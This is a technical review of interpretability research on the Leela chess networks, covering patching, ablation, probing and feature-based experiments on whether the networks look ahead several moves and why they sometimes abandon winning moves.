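The attention weights for each of the 64 receiving squares add up to 1, so the head distributes 64 units of attention in total. The single weight can account for at most one of them, so that control removes at least 63, including everything that g6 receives through this head from squares other than h4. The harm must therefore come from losing the connection between h4 and g6, not from general damage to the head.

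The result is weaker as an explanation of how Leela solves most of these puzzles, because the fall was 1.5 or less in nearly 90% of them. The information may reach the first move's target through other heads, or the network may not need it. The researchers inspected by hand some puzzles where their interventions had almost no effect, and in many of them they found reasons to expect none. Jenner conceded to Filan that this perhaps should not convince readers.

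L12H12 also seems to have a narrower function than its average effect would imply. When the first two target squares differ, removing the single weight does less harm than removing the other 4,095, the reverse of the result for the full set. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in these positions. Patching its output also has a much smaller effect there, so the head is less important in these positions.

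Cruz divided the puzzles more finely and found the same pattern. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average in puzzles like the one with the knight, where the opponent captures on the 1st move's target square and the 3rd move lands elsewhere. No single head had a strong effect when the opponent replied on a different square and the player then either captured there or moved to a third square. The head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices, or for exchanges on one square. Any look-ahead in other positions would have to be spread over several heads or take a different form.

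The shared target square causes a further ambiguity. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, so information moving from h4 to g6 could just as well be passing from the 3rd move to the 2nd as to the 1st. Jenner and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares. Removing the weight that connects the 3rd target to the 2nd had even less effect than removing the one that connects the 3rd target to the 1st. This favors their reading only mildly, because L12H12 matters little in those puzzles.

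### Forward in time: heads that follow the pieces

Looking ahead also requires working out what a future move would achieve, such as what follows once the rook on h4 attacks along the h-file and the fourth rank. Jenner and colleagues looked for this process in attention heads whose patterns resemble the moves of particular pieces. In a rook head, each square exchanges information mostly with squares that a rook could reach from it. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention weights in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

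The analysis leaves out pawns, queens and kings. Pawns move one way and capture another, and different heads seem to handle the two. Few heads match the queen's moves, perhaps because the network combines rook and bishop heads for them. The puzzles contain too few king moves to study.

If Leela uses these heads to analyse the 3rd move, information should flow out of that move's target square through the heads for the type of piece that will land there. Jenner and colleagues call this direction "forward in time", since it concerns what would happen after the 3rd move. They blocked this flow in those heads by setting to zero the attention weights that let other squares take information from the target square. The only exception was the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

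In the knight puzzle, this would prevent every square except d4 from receiving information from h4 through a rook head. The network should then have trouble detecting that the rook gives mate from h4. The experiment did not include this puzzle, because it used only principal variations longer than three moves. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which the 3rd move still had consequences to analyse, and in this puzzle the 3rd move ends the game.

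The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this intervention is larger. For a rook move, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, which is still only about 0.1% of the network's attention weights.

Two controls had little effect. One blocked the 3rd target square in the heads for *other* types of piece, and the other blocked a random square in the heads for the right type. The damage therefore depends on blocking the right square in the heads for the right type of piece, as one would expect if the network were working out what a rook on h4 would do.

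The rook heads might also serve a simpler purpose, establishing which squares are connected along open lines on the present board. Even a stored pattern for the knight sacrifice would require the information that the line from h4 to h8 will be open. Jenner and colleagues accept that the heads probably have many functions unrelated to look-ahead. The experiment shows that the network needs information about the squares a piece could reach from its future position, but it doesn't show whether the network gets this information by following the line of play. The dispute over search and recall depends largely on that question.

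### The same tests on the value output

The effects described so far are on the policy output. Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments with the value output, using the log odds of a win, and obtained similar results. L12H12 was about as important as before, with an average effect of 0.49. Another head, L14H3, was also very important for the value output.

They expected this agreement because the two heads share the body of the network, where almost all of the computation takes place. The policy head scores a move from only two squares, which could explain why the network collects information on the 1st move's target. The value head takes a short summary from each of the 64 squares, so it could use information about the rook directly from h4. But cutting the connection to the 1st target still lowers the predicted chance of winning. This suggests that L12H12 contributes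 to Leela's assessment that the sacrifice works, as well as to the score of the sacrificing move.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

A probe can test more directly than an intervention whether the activations identify a future move. The researchers first considered probing for whole future positions, but they didn't know how the network would represent one, or which it would represent if several were likely. Their findings about L12H12 suggested a simpler probe, for a single square. If the head can match the 1st move's target square with the 3rd's, a probe that works the same way might find the 3rd move's target square from the 1st's.

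Their probe has two steps. Let h_y be the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The first step gives every square y a probability of being the 3rd target:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c )

U and V are 32 × 768 matrices that the researchers fit to the puzzles, and c is a fitted constant. U reduces the activations on y to 32 numbers, and V does the same for the activations on t₁. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so a square scores highly if its list matches that of the first target. Attention heads compare squares in the same way. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two sets of activations.

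The second step finds the square that the piece comes from, s₃, using new matrices and a new constant:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_{t₃} + c′ )

For the knight puzzle, the first step starts from the activations on g6, the target square of Leela's preferred move, and should choose h4 from the 64 squares. The second step starts from h4 and should choose d4. The second step receives the true 3rd target during training, but in testing it uses the one that the first step predicted.

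Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles, about 15,750, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly increased from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, at 92% plus or minus one percentage point. This is the accuracy for predicting the target square, although the abstract describes it as the accuracy for predicting the move. The number of rows in the matrices and the other training settings made almost no difference.

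The peak after layer 12 may be partly due to L12H12. The probe works by comparing squares, and this head makes h4 and g6 more similar by adding information from h4 to g6. This would not make the result spurious, since the head could attend to h4 only if earlier layers had already marked it in some way.

The same kind of probe reached only 15%, with a margin of two points, on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so most of the 92% must come from something Leela learned. Choosing a square at random would give 1.6%. The random network passes on some information from its input about the pieces and the squares they can reach, and the probe can evidently use some of it.

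The probe's higher accuracy on Leela than on a random network doesn't by itself show that Leela looks ahead. The probe would also do much better on a network that had only learned to mark squares from which a piece could attack the king, even if that network represented no line of play. A fairer test would compare Leela with a weaker *trained* network, or check whether the probe can distinguish the original puzzles from altered ones in which the 3rd move changes. High accuracy was also possible only because the filter had removed puzzles with several plausible replies. In an ordinary position, the opponent may have three reasonable moves, each of which the player would answer differently.

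The researchers also have not shown that what the probe detects affects Leela's choice of move. Filan asked whether removing the representation the probe had found would stop Leela from preparing for the future move. Jenner replied that subtracting it often makes Leela play worse, but that other changes of similar size to the activations do comparable damage. The researchers had not managed to make Leela prefer a different line by adding something to the activations. That would have been much stronger evidence, because random damage can spoil a good move but is unlikely to produce a particular alternative.

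The strongest reason to consider the probe and the interventions together is that they have different weaknesses but identify the same square in the same part of the network. Anyone who rejects look-ahead has to explain why the probe finds the 3rd move's target square in the activations where interfering with that square does the most harm, and why the head that connects it to the 1st move's target comes a layer or two later.

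### The missing algorithm

Each step in the following account of the knight puzzle fits some experiment, but no one has followed a single puzzle through all the steps. Rook heads would establish that a rook on h4 attacks the king on h8, and the network would store this on h4 by about layer 10. L12H12 would then carry the information to g6, and the policy head would give the knight move a high score.

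The account is also missing several steps, including how the network comes to consider h4 out of all the squares White's pieces could reach. The pawn's capture on g6 has to open the h-file before the rook can give mate, and no experiment shows where the network computes this. Jenner and colleagues point out that other heads may also carry information back to the first move, and that many heads involved in look-ahead probably do not specialise in one type of piece.

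Leela computes an extra term from the whole board and adds it to its attention weights, which makes the mechanism particularly hard to trace. The researchers could measure the resulting weight between h4 and g6 and remove it, but they did not try to explain why it is large in one position and small in another. The probe succeeds without access to the extra term, which indicates that the activations on the two squares are often enough to find the connection.

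In the post, Jenner writes that it was surprisingly easy to find decent evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about Leela's algorithms. He had expected the evidence and the understanding to come together. He told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead happens in every position, because networks probably have difficulty switching a mechanism off completely, but that it has little influence where simpler rules already give the answer. The experiments cannot confirm this, because if an ablation changes nothing in an easy position, the look-ahead may be absent, or it may favor the same move as a simpler rule.

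## How many moves ahead does Leela look, and along how many lines?

Cruz extended the patching, ablation and probing experiments to longer lines and to positions where Leela gives two moves similar probabilities. In some kinds of puzzle, the target square of the 5th move clearly affects Leela's choice of the 1st, but the signal from the 7th move is faint. Two lines can both affect the choice, although the experiments do not show that Leela compares how they end.

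### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Even in three-move lines, Leela behaves differently depending on whether the opponent's reply captures on the first move's target square or lands elsewhere. Longer lines allow many more combinations of repeated and new target squares, so Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering its target squares in the order they first appear.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the knight lands on g6, which becomes square 1. The pawn captures on g6, so the second digit is also 1. The rook then lands on a new square, h4, which becomes 2. The label is 112, or M112 to mark that the line ends in mate. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. In a 122 puzzle, the 3rd move captures the piece that made the 2nd. If the rook on h4 did not give mate, Black's queen captured it there, and White's next move landed on a third square, the label would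 be 11223.

An average over all puzzles can hide an effect that is strong in one type and absent in another. The labels also identify puzzles where patching cannot separate two moves. In 11231, for example, the 5th move lands on the same square as the 1st, and the policy head uses that square to score the 1st move, so patching it would have an effect even if the network did not consider the 5th. Cruz reports only types with at least 50 puzzles, and ignores the squares where pieces start because they again had little direct effect.

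### The 5th and 7th moves

To study five-move lines, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles of Jenner and colleagues. Patching the 5th move's target square lowered the log odds of the right first move in most types of puzzle, but by very different amounts. Three of the types begin with a capture on the 1st move's target square.

| Label | The 3rd, 4th and 5th moves | Effect of patching the 5th target |
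|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move, and the 5th move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The 5th move captures the piece that made the 4th | Barely visible |

In three-move puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target follows the same order, with the most effect in 112, less in 123 and the least in 122. The effect of patching a future move's target therefore depends on how that move relates to the two moves before it, as well as on how far ahead it is. The effect may be weak in 122 and 11233 because recapturing a piece often needs little preparation, so the network needs little information about the recapture.

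The probes are less accurate for moves further ahead. In 12345 puzzles, where every move has its own target square, they identify both players' moves with high accuracy, which is generally highest after layer 13. But the opponent's 4th move is harder to identify than the player's 5th, even though Leela would need the 4th move first if it worked through the line one move at a time. The probe may simply be poor at decoding the form in which Leela stores the opponent's moves. Patching doesn't settle this, because Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate 4th target square had a significant direct effect.

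To study the 7th move, Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with solutions of exactly seven moves. The 7th move is the player's fourth, so in a mate in four it is the mating move. The probe identifies the move's target square only slightly better in Leela than in a copy with random parameters. Patching the square has a small effect in most types of puzzle. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

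The puzzles may also explain the weak signal. Suitable seven-move puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filter. The small comparison network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela had to find only the first three moves of the solution, so by the 7th move the line it would play may differ from the published one, and the experiment would then check the wrong square. The probe was also trained on at most 2,200 puzzles, compared with nearly 16,000 in the original experiment.

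Cruz writes in the abstract that Leela can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead. This claim goes beyond the experiments, which test for target squares. A network could mark a square as important to an attack without representing where the other pieces will be when the attacker arrives.

### One attention head at several points in the line

In three-move puzzles, the attention head L12H12 carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. Cruz tested what the head does in longer puzzles by setting single attention weights to zero. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th target to both the 1st and the 3rd. In 11234 puzzles, the effect is weaker and reaches only the 1st target. In 12344 puzzles, where the 5th move captures the piece that made the 4th, the head carries nothing directly from the 5th target. In a few seven-move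 types, it carries a little information from the 7th target to the 1st.

Cruz suggests that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. In this pattern, the player lands on a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move lands on a different square. The pattern can span moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and when it occurs more than once, the later occurrence usually has the larger effect. A single mechanism for several depths would suggest that training produced a general method instead of a separate rule for each distance.

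Some puzzle types don't fit the hypothesis. In 12334, the pattern occurs in moves 3 to 5, so the head should mainly carry information from the 5th target, but it mostly carries information from the 3rd target to the 1st. In 12344, Cruz expected some information to pass from the 3rd target to the 1st but found the head doing something else. Cruz also formed the hypothesis from the results for these puzzle types, so the types that fit it are weaker evidence than correct predictions about new types would be.

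L12H12 might also carry no information about the order of moves. If it connects any square that is important to an attack with the target of a promising first move, the same connection would appear whether the important move came 3rd, 5th or 7th. The head matters more in 112 puzzles that end in mate than in those that don't, as one would expect if it often connects a mating square with the move that prepares the mate.

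L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in lines without mate. It has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in some longer ones it carries information from the 3rd target square to the 1st. In 11231 puzzles, Leela depends on it more than on L12H12. The division between the two heads is not clean, however. Patching L12H17 also has a strong effect in 11222 and 12223 puzzles, although neither type fits Cruz's description of the head as serving lines that begin with a capture on the first target square and whose last two moves land on different squares. A third head, L13H3, has a smaller effect in some puzzle types, and no single head matters much in 12233 or 12234 puzzles.

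### Two lines in one position

The original experiments used puzzles with one clear line. Cruz searched for positions with exactly two. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met the main conditions:

- Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After each first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%.
- One of the two lines is the solution, which has three moves and does not end in mate.
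- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Cruz altered each position in a way that spoiled both lines, A and B, and then patched one square at a time. Patching the target square of B's 1st move consistently raised the odds of A's 1st move. This is unsurprising, because the policy head uses that square to score B's 1st move. Patching the target square of B's *3rd* move also often raised the odds of A's 1st move. Both results held with A and B swapped. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four types Cruz plots. The effects seem largest in the types where L12H12 is important.

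This is good evidence that squares from two different lines can affect the decision in the same forward pass. If Leela stored a continuation only for its preferred move, interfering with the other continuation should have little effect.

This result is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two lines, because the softmax would produce the same effect without any earlier comparison. When only two moves have appreciable probability, the log odds of A's first move are its score minus the score of B's first move. If patching lowers B's score by 0.5, the log odds of A rise by 0.5, even if A's score hasn't changed. If the two scores started equal, A's probability would rise from 50% to 62%. Measuring the scores separately would show whether damage to B's continuation also changes A's score.

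L12H12 seems to process the two lines independently. It moves information from the target square of line A's 3rd move to that of A's 1st move, and does the same for line B, but moves little information between the lines. The lines' scores may therefore interact only at the output, though other heads could connect the lines.

The choice of puzzles also limits the result. Each Lichess puzzle has only one winning first move, so the second line is one that Leela rates too highly. In these positions Leela has failed to separate the winning move from an inferior one, so they can't show whether it usually compares outcomes well.

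Cruz also wanted to test positions where two different first moves lead to mate in two, but found no such puzzle of the 112 type on Lichess and built some by hand. In one, Leela chose neither mate, though L12H12 still weakly connected the mating squares with the right first moves. When Cruz made the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the connections became much stronger. The head also connected the mating square of one line with the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign of a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines, but the head could equally be matching mating squares with preparatory moves without distinguishing between the lines.

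Jenner described to Filan an informal test that bears more directly on whether Leela compares lines. He and his colleagues set up a few positions with two moves that could start a mating sequence and watched the value output. Interfering with one of the moves left the evaluation high, while interfering with both made it drop by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner thought this looked like a logical "or", in which either route is enough to win. The value output gives one prediction for the whole position, so competition between move probabilities cannot explain the result.

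The limited range of the output might explain the effect. Suppose each route adds 3 to the log odds of winning and the network adds them up, for a total of 6. The predicted chance of winning is then 99.8% with both routes, 95% with one and 50% with neither. Removing the second route lowers the prediction far more than removing the first, even though the network only adds their contributions. Jenner's team never tested the effect across many puzzles or published it.

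### Splitting BT4's computation into features

Lin and colleagues used a method that does not require researchers to choose squares from a known solution. They studied BT4, the wider Leela transformer, which represents each square with 1,024 numbers and has 32 attention heads in each of its 15 layers. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which recalculates the numbers on each square without using the other squares. Single numbers in such a network are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated things.

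The researchers therefore trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, that has to produce nearly the same output from a few active parts. It computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the MLP's input on one square and ŷ the approximation of its output. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features, and TopK sets all but the 30 largest to zero. Each active feature then adds its own fixed list of numbers to the output, scaled by how active it is.

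For attention, they trained a similar substitute called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each of its features has its own attention pattern and carries only one number from each square. On square i, its activation is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is the number from square j and A_ij is the attention weight. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square, so the researchers can see, for example, that a feature is active on h7 because of a bishop on d3.

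They interpreted features by looking at the positions where each was most active, then tested some interpretations with rules. The rule for one feature, which is active on the opponent's knights, matched perfectly. Rules for the more tactical features fit less well. For a feature marking squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate, 64.5% of activations met the rule. Three chess players also rated the consistency of features on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single MLP neurons.

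The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they replace, but attention in the middle layers is among the parts they reproduce least well. Some of the information that moves between squares in those layers may therefore be missing from the features.

Lin and colleagues then built what they call a reasoning pathway for a given move:

1. They removed each active feature's contribution from BT4's activations in turn, and recorded how the move's probability changed.
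2. They kept the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example.
3. They removed each of these again and measured the change in later features, drawing a connection where a later feature changed by more than 10%.

These interventions act on BT4 itself, so their effects are real even where the substitutes are inaccurate. The interpretation of each feature is less certain.

### A mate in one that BT4 undervalues

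The main example is a position where White can mate by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It ranks a pawn capture on g7 higher, at 35.8%, and gives a queen capture on d7 26.1%. This is a rare failure for BT4, which finds nearly every mate in one.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. The researchers found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. They also found a feature that marks squares the opponent's rook covers along its rank. It was active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not on h7.

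A third group of interventions involved White's pawn on g2. Removing this pawn raises the probability of the mate to 91.7%, although the pawn has no part in the mate. The next table compares the interventions on the activations, with changes in log odds calculated from the published probabilities.

| Intervention | Probability of the mate | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | 0 |
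| Cut the connection from d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.35% | −0.28 |
| Subtract twice the output of these three features | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32% | −1.37 |
| Remove the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |

Cutting the bishop's connection has only a small effect, which Lin and colleagues attribute to similar features in several layers that can stand in for one another. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret, because subtracting twice a feature's output removes it and then pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Copying the rook feature is the most convincing of the three tests, because it adds the false information that the rook defends h7, and the network's preference changes accordingly.

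The researchers attribute BT4's mistake to overestimating the defensive needs connected with the g2 pawn. Removing the feature for that pawn changes the move, but doing so in the first layer is nearly the same as removing the pawn from the input. Interventions on the later steps in their explanation had much smaller effects. Strengthening the intervention on a feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook or queen threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%. Most of the rise to 90.6% remains unexplained.

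None of this requires look-ahead beyond the present move, because in the current position the bishop already protects h7 and the rook does not. The example shows that BT4 combines such facts across squares and that researchers can follow part of the calculation.

### The rook on h4 again

An example in the appendix concerns future moves more directly. Lin and colleagues built a pathway for Jenner and colleagues' example, in which a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares the rook's mate on h4. The pathway contains a feature that represents the black h7 pawn's control of g6, which lets Black capture the knight, and a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack. An attention feature in BT4's last layer then carries information from the rook's attack back to g6, where it supports the sacrifice.

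The agreement matters because BT4 is a different network, and the method selected features by their effect on the move, without h4 being specified in advance. The pawn's control of g6 may also be a trace of the opponent's reply, which patching had failed to find in the smaller Leela network. But this is only one position, and its explanation is well known. Lin and colleagues report no test in which they cut the connection from h4 to g6 or made the rook's move seem impossible. The rook-attack features might represent only that a rook could attack from h4, and not the position after the pawn has captured.

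Two other pathways concern threats and plans. In one, features in BT4's last two layers mark h7 as a square that a knight can defend to prevent mate, then carry this information to the square where the knight moves. In the other, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5 that a player rated above 2100 might miss. The researchers link this pathway to opening a file for the rook, a later queen check on f7 and a likely reply by Black's queen. This account covers several future moves, but it depends on how the researchers interpret the features.

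### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. The average was 7.05%, so the two moves typically shared about 13 of their 100 features. Random sets would score 0.17% on the same measure.

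| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: top two probabilities differ by more than 0.8 | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Confused: they differ by less than 0.2 | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |

Features also affect later features in their own move's pathway far more than those in the other move's. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the other pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

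The policy head accounts for part of this separation, as the researchers recognise, because it requires the features that matter to end up on a move's source and target squares. In 1,000 random positions, the share of the features' total effect that fell on these two squares rose through the layers and approached 100% in the last. Two moves with different squares will therefore tend to have different features near the output, regardless of how the network chose them.

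The low overlap in confident positions may also be partly due to noise. When the top two probabilities differ by more than 0.8, the second move has a probability below 10%. Lin and colleagues say they mainly analyse moves above 25% because less probable ones are more affected by noise. Noise in the ranking of features for the second move would lower the overlap even if the two calculations had much in common.

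A pathway also differs from a line of play. It includes everything that affects one candidate move, which may be a future move, a piece that protects a square, or both. Parallel pathways therefore show that BT4 scores different moves largely from different information. To show that it also compares the lines that follow those moves, an experiment would have to change the outcome of one line and find an effect on the other move's score before the softmax.

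## Why does Leela sometimes find the winning move and then play another?

In thousands of difficult chess puzzles, Leela's intermediate layers favor the winning move but its final output favors another. Sandmann and colleagues, who call these "forgotten puzzles", repeated the look-ahead tests on them and found that Leela still represents the player's next move in the winning line, and that the winning move's score still depends on that representation. They attribute the final choice to a learned preference for safe play, which suppresses the winning move mainly in the last layer. If they are right, a wrong answer does not show that the network failed to look ahead.

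### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens, which researchers first used on language models, feeds the activations from an intermediate layer straight into the output head. In Leela, the policy head takes the activations on all 64 squares after, say, layer 8 and turns them into a probability for each legal move.

The logit lens can work because each layer's attention heads and MLP add their outputs to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so the activations keep roughly the same format throughout the network. In most recent transformers, the logit lens gives the same result as running the network with the outputs of all later attention heads and MLPs set to zero.

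Leela needs a modified version because it normalises the activations after every addition. Normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers on each square to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. If h is the list of numbers on one square, a layer computes

h′ = Norm(α · h + attention output)

h″ = Norm(α · h′ + MLP output)

where α is a constant of about 2.34. The layer numbers run from 0 to 14, so activations from layer 8 would normally go through 12 more normalisations before reaching the policy head. Without those steps, they would not have the form that the head expects. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the later normalisations and their learned scales, but set the later attention outputs, MLP outputs and biases to zero. Keeping the normalisation biases would have been defensible too, but it changed the share of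 puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations. If it produces a bad move when applied to an early layer, that layer may still contain better information in a form the head cannot use. A good move is therefore stronger evidence of what the layer has computed than a bad one. Researchers sometimes train a small translator for each layer to convert its activations into a form the head can use. But they train it to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between early layers and the final output that matter here.

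### Playing strength by layer

The researchers held a tournament between 16 versions of Leela to measure how strong each layer's preferred moves are. One version took its moves from the first layer's input, 14 took theirs from intermediate layers, and one was the full network. Each pair played 200 openings with both colors. The researchers set the rating scale by fixing the Leela policy network that Ruoss and colleagues had tested at its earlier rating of 2292.

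| Moves read from | Elo | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 258 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 384 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 89 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 35 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 239 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 314 |
| Full network | 2268 | 598 |

Strength rises quickly at first, levels off until about layer 10, and then more than doubles on this scale. The last layer adds almost 600 points, so the full network would score about 97% against the version that stops at layer 13. Blitz ratings from games against other bots on Lichess showed a similar late rise, from 1482 at layer 13 to 2099 for the full network.

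The sharp rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. This is consistent with look-ahead contributing to Leela's strength, but the largest gain comes two layers later, and the heads in layer 12 do many other things.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the first version of the same paper, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether a network refines its answer smoothly from layer to layer. Playing strength rises fairly steadily, but the ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until around layer 12. The spread of probability over the moves stays about the same, so the later layers mostly replace earlier preferences instead of concentrating probability on them.

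In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6. The top move in layers 9 and 10 is a queen check that loses the queen. Layer 12 gives 51.7% to playing the rook to h6 at once, and the final output gives 87.6% to the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the early rook move as a positional idea.

Another explanation is possible because the policy head scores a move partly from its target square. Activations that mark h6 as important for the 3rd move could therefore raise the score of any move that lands there now. A knight move and a pawn move to h6 also gain probability at layer 12, reaching 9.2% and 3.9%, but the final output reduces all three moves to about 0.2%. One position cannot establish this explanation, but it shows how an intermediate layer could favor a move for reasons largely unrelated to its merits as a 1st move.

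### A mate in two that Leela forgets

In the researchers' main example, Black's queen on h3 can capture on f1 with check, and Black mates on the next turn. The table shows the probability of that capture and of four other queen moves.

| Queen move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes f1 (the solution) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
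| Takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Takes g3 | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to c8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Retreats to d7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move already has the highest probability at layer 0, but the network can hardly have calculated the mate by then, because 98% of the probability goes to the queen's four possible captures, one of which happens to be right. Layer 12 is better evidence of calculation, since the winning capture gets 88.3% and the other three get less than 6% together. The last two layers then shift most of the probability to retreats.

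The winning move's remaining 5.8% probability depends heavily on attention head L12H12. When the researchers removed the head's attention weight between the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, that probability fell to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds.

The value output doesn't reflect the mate either, giving Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. But if the researchers make the capture on the board and run the network again, the chance of winning rises to 99.8%. If they play the retreat to c8 instead, it is 0.3%.

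### The profile of forgotten puzzles

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched Lichess for such puzzles with a filter similar to Jenner and colleagues'. The filter required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the position before that move was on the board. The search found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the same filter yielded 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

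- In 87.3%, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the line.
- The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%.
- Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.
- The solution ends in mate in 45.6%, and about half of these are mates in two.

This filter favors sacrifices, which partly explains their high share. The 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used did not go through it, so they give a fairer comparison. There, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

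Some of the puzzles counted as forgotten are much clearer cases than others. In one, a rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% in the output. In another, a queen sacrifice that forces mate narrowly loses to a pawn move, 35.99% to 36.12%.

The definition also includes some lucky guesses. A puzzle can qualify at any of 15 points, from the input to layer 13, and the early layers favor captures and checks, which make up most of the solutions. The correct move still leads at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It leads in 63.4% after the attention heads of the last layer. In all of those, the last MLP, a small part of the network, puts another move on top.

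The researchers also applied the logit lens to four other Leela networks of different sizes and found forgotten puzzles in every one.

### Does Leela look ahead in forgotten puzzles?

If early layers favored the correct move only because of a general preference for captures, the next move of the winning line should have no special importance inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments of Jenner and colleagues. They measured how each intervention changed the log odds of the correct move, which still has some probability even when Leela plays another.

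Patching the 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Look-ahead counted as present if this effect exceeded 95% of the effects from patching random squares, which was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 testable forgotten puzzles. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about as often as in the original experiment. L12H17 and L13H3, two other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, behaved similarly.

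On forgotten puzzles, where Leela finds the winning move but then plays another, the probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference probably comes from harder positions. On forgotten puzzles, the probe also had to start from the correct 1st target square, because Leela prefers a different move.

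The researchers also tested whether the intermediate layers need this information to prefer the right move. They took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, removed attention weights, and read layer 13 again.

| Weights removed | Correct move no longer leads at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The 3rd-to-1st weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
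| The 3rd-to-1st weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

In a substantial share of these puzzles, then, layer 13 favors the right move because of information from the 3rd move's target square. The true share could be higher, since the same information may reach the 1st move's target square by other routes. Leela may solve some of the remaining puzzles by a simpler rule.

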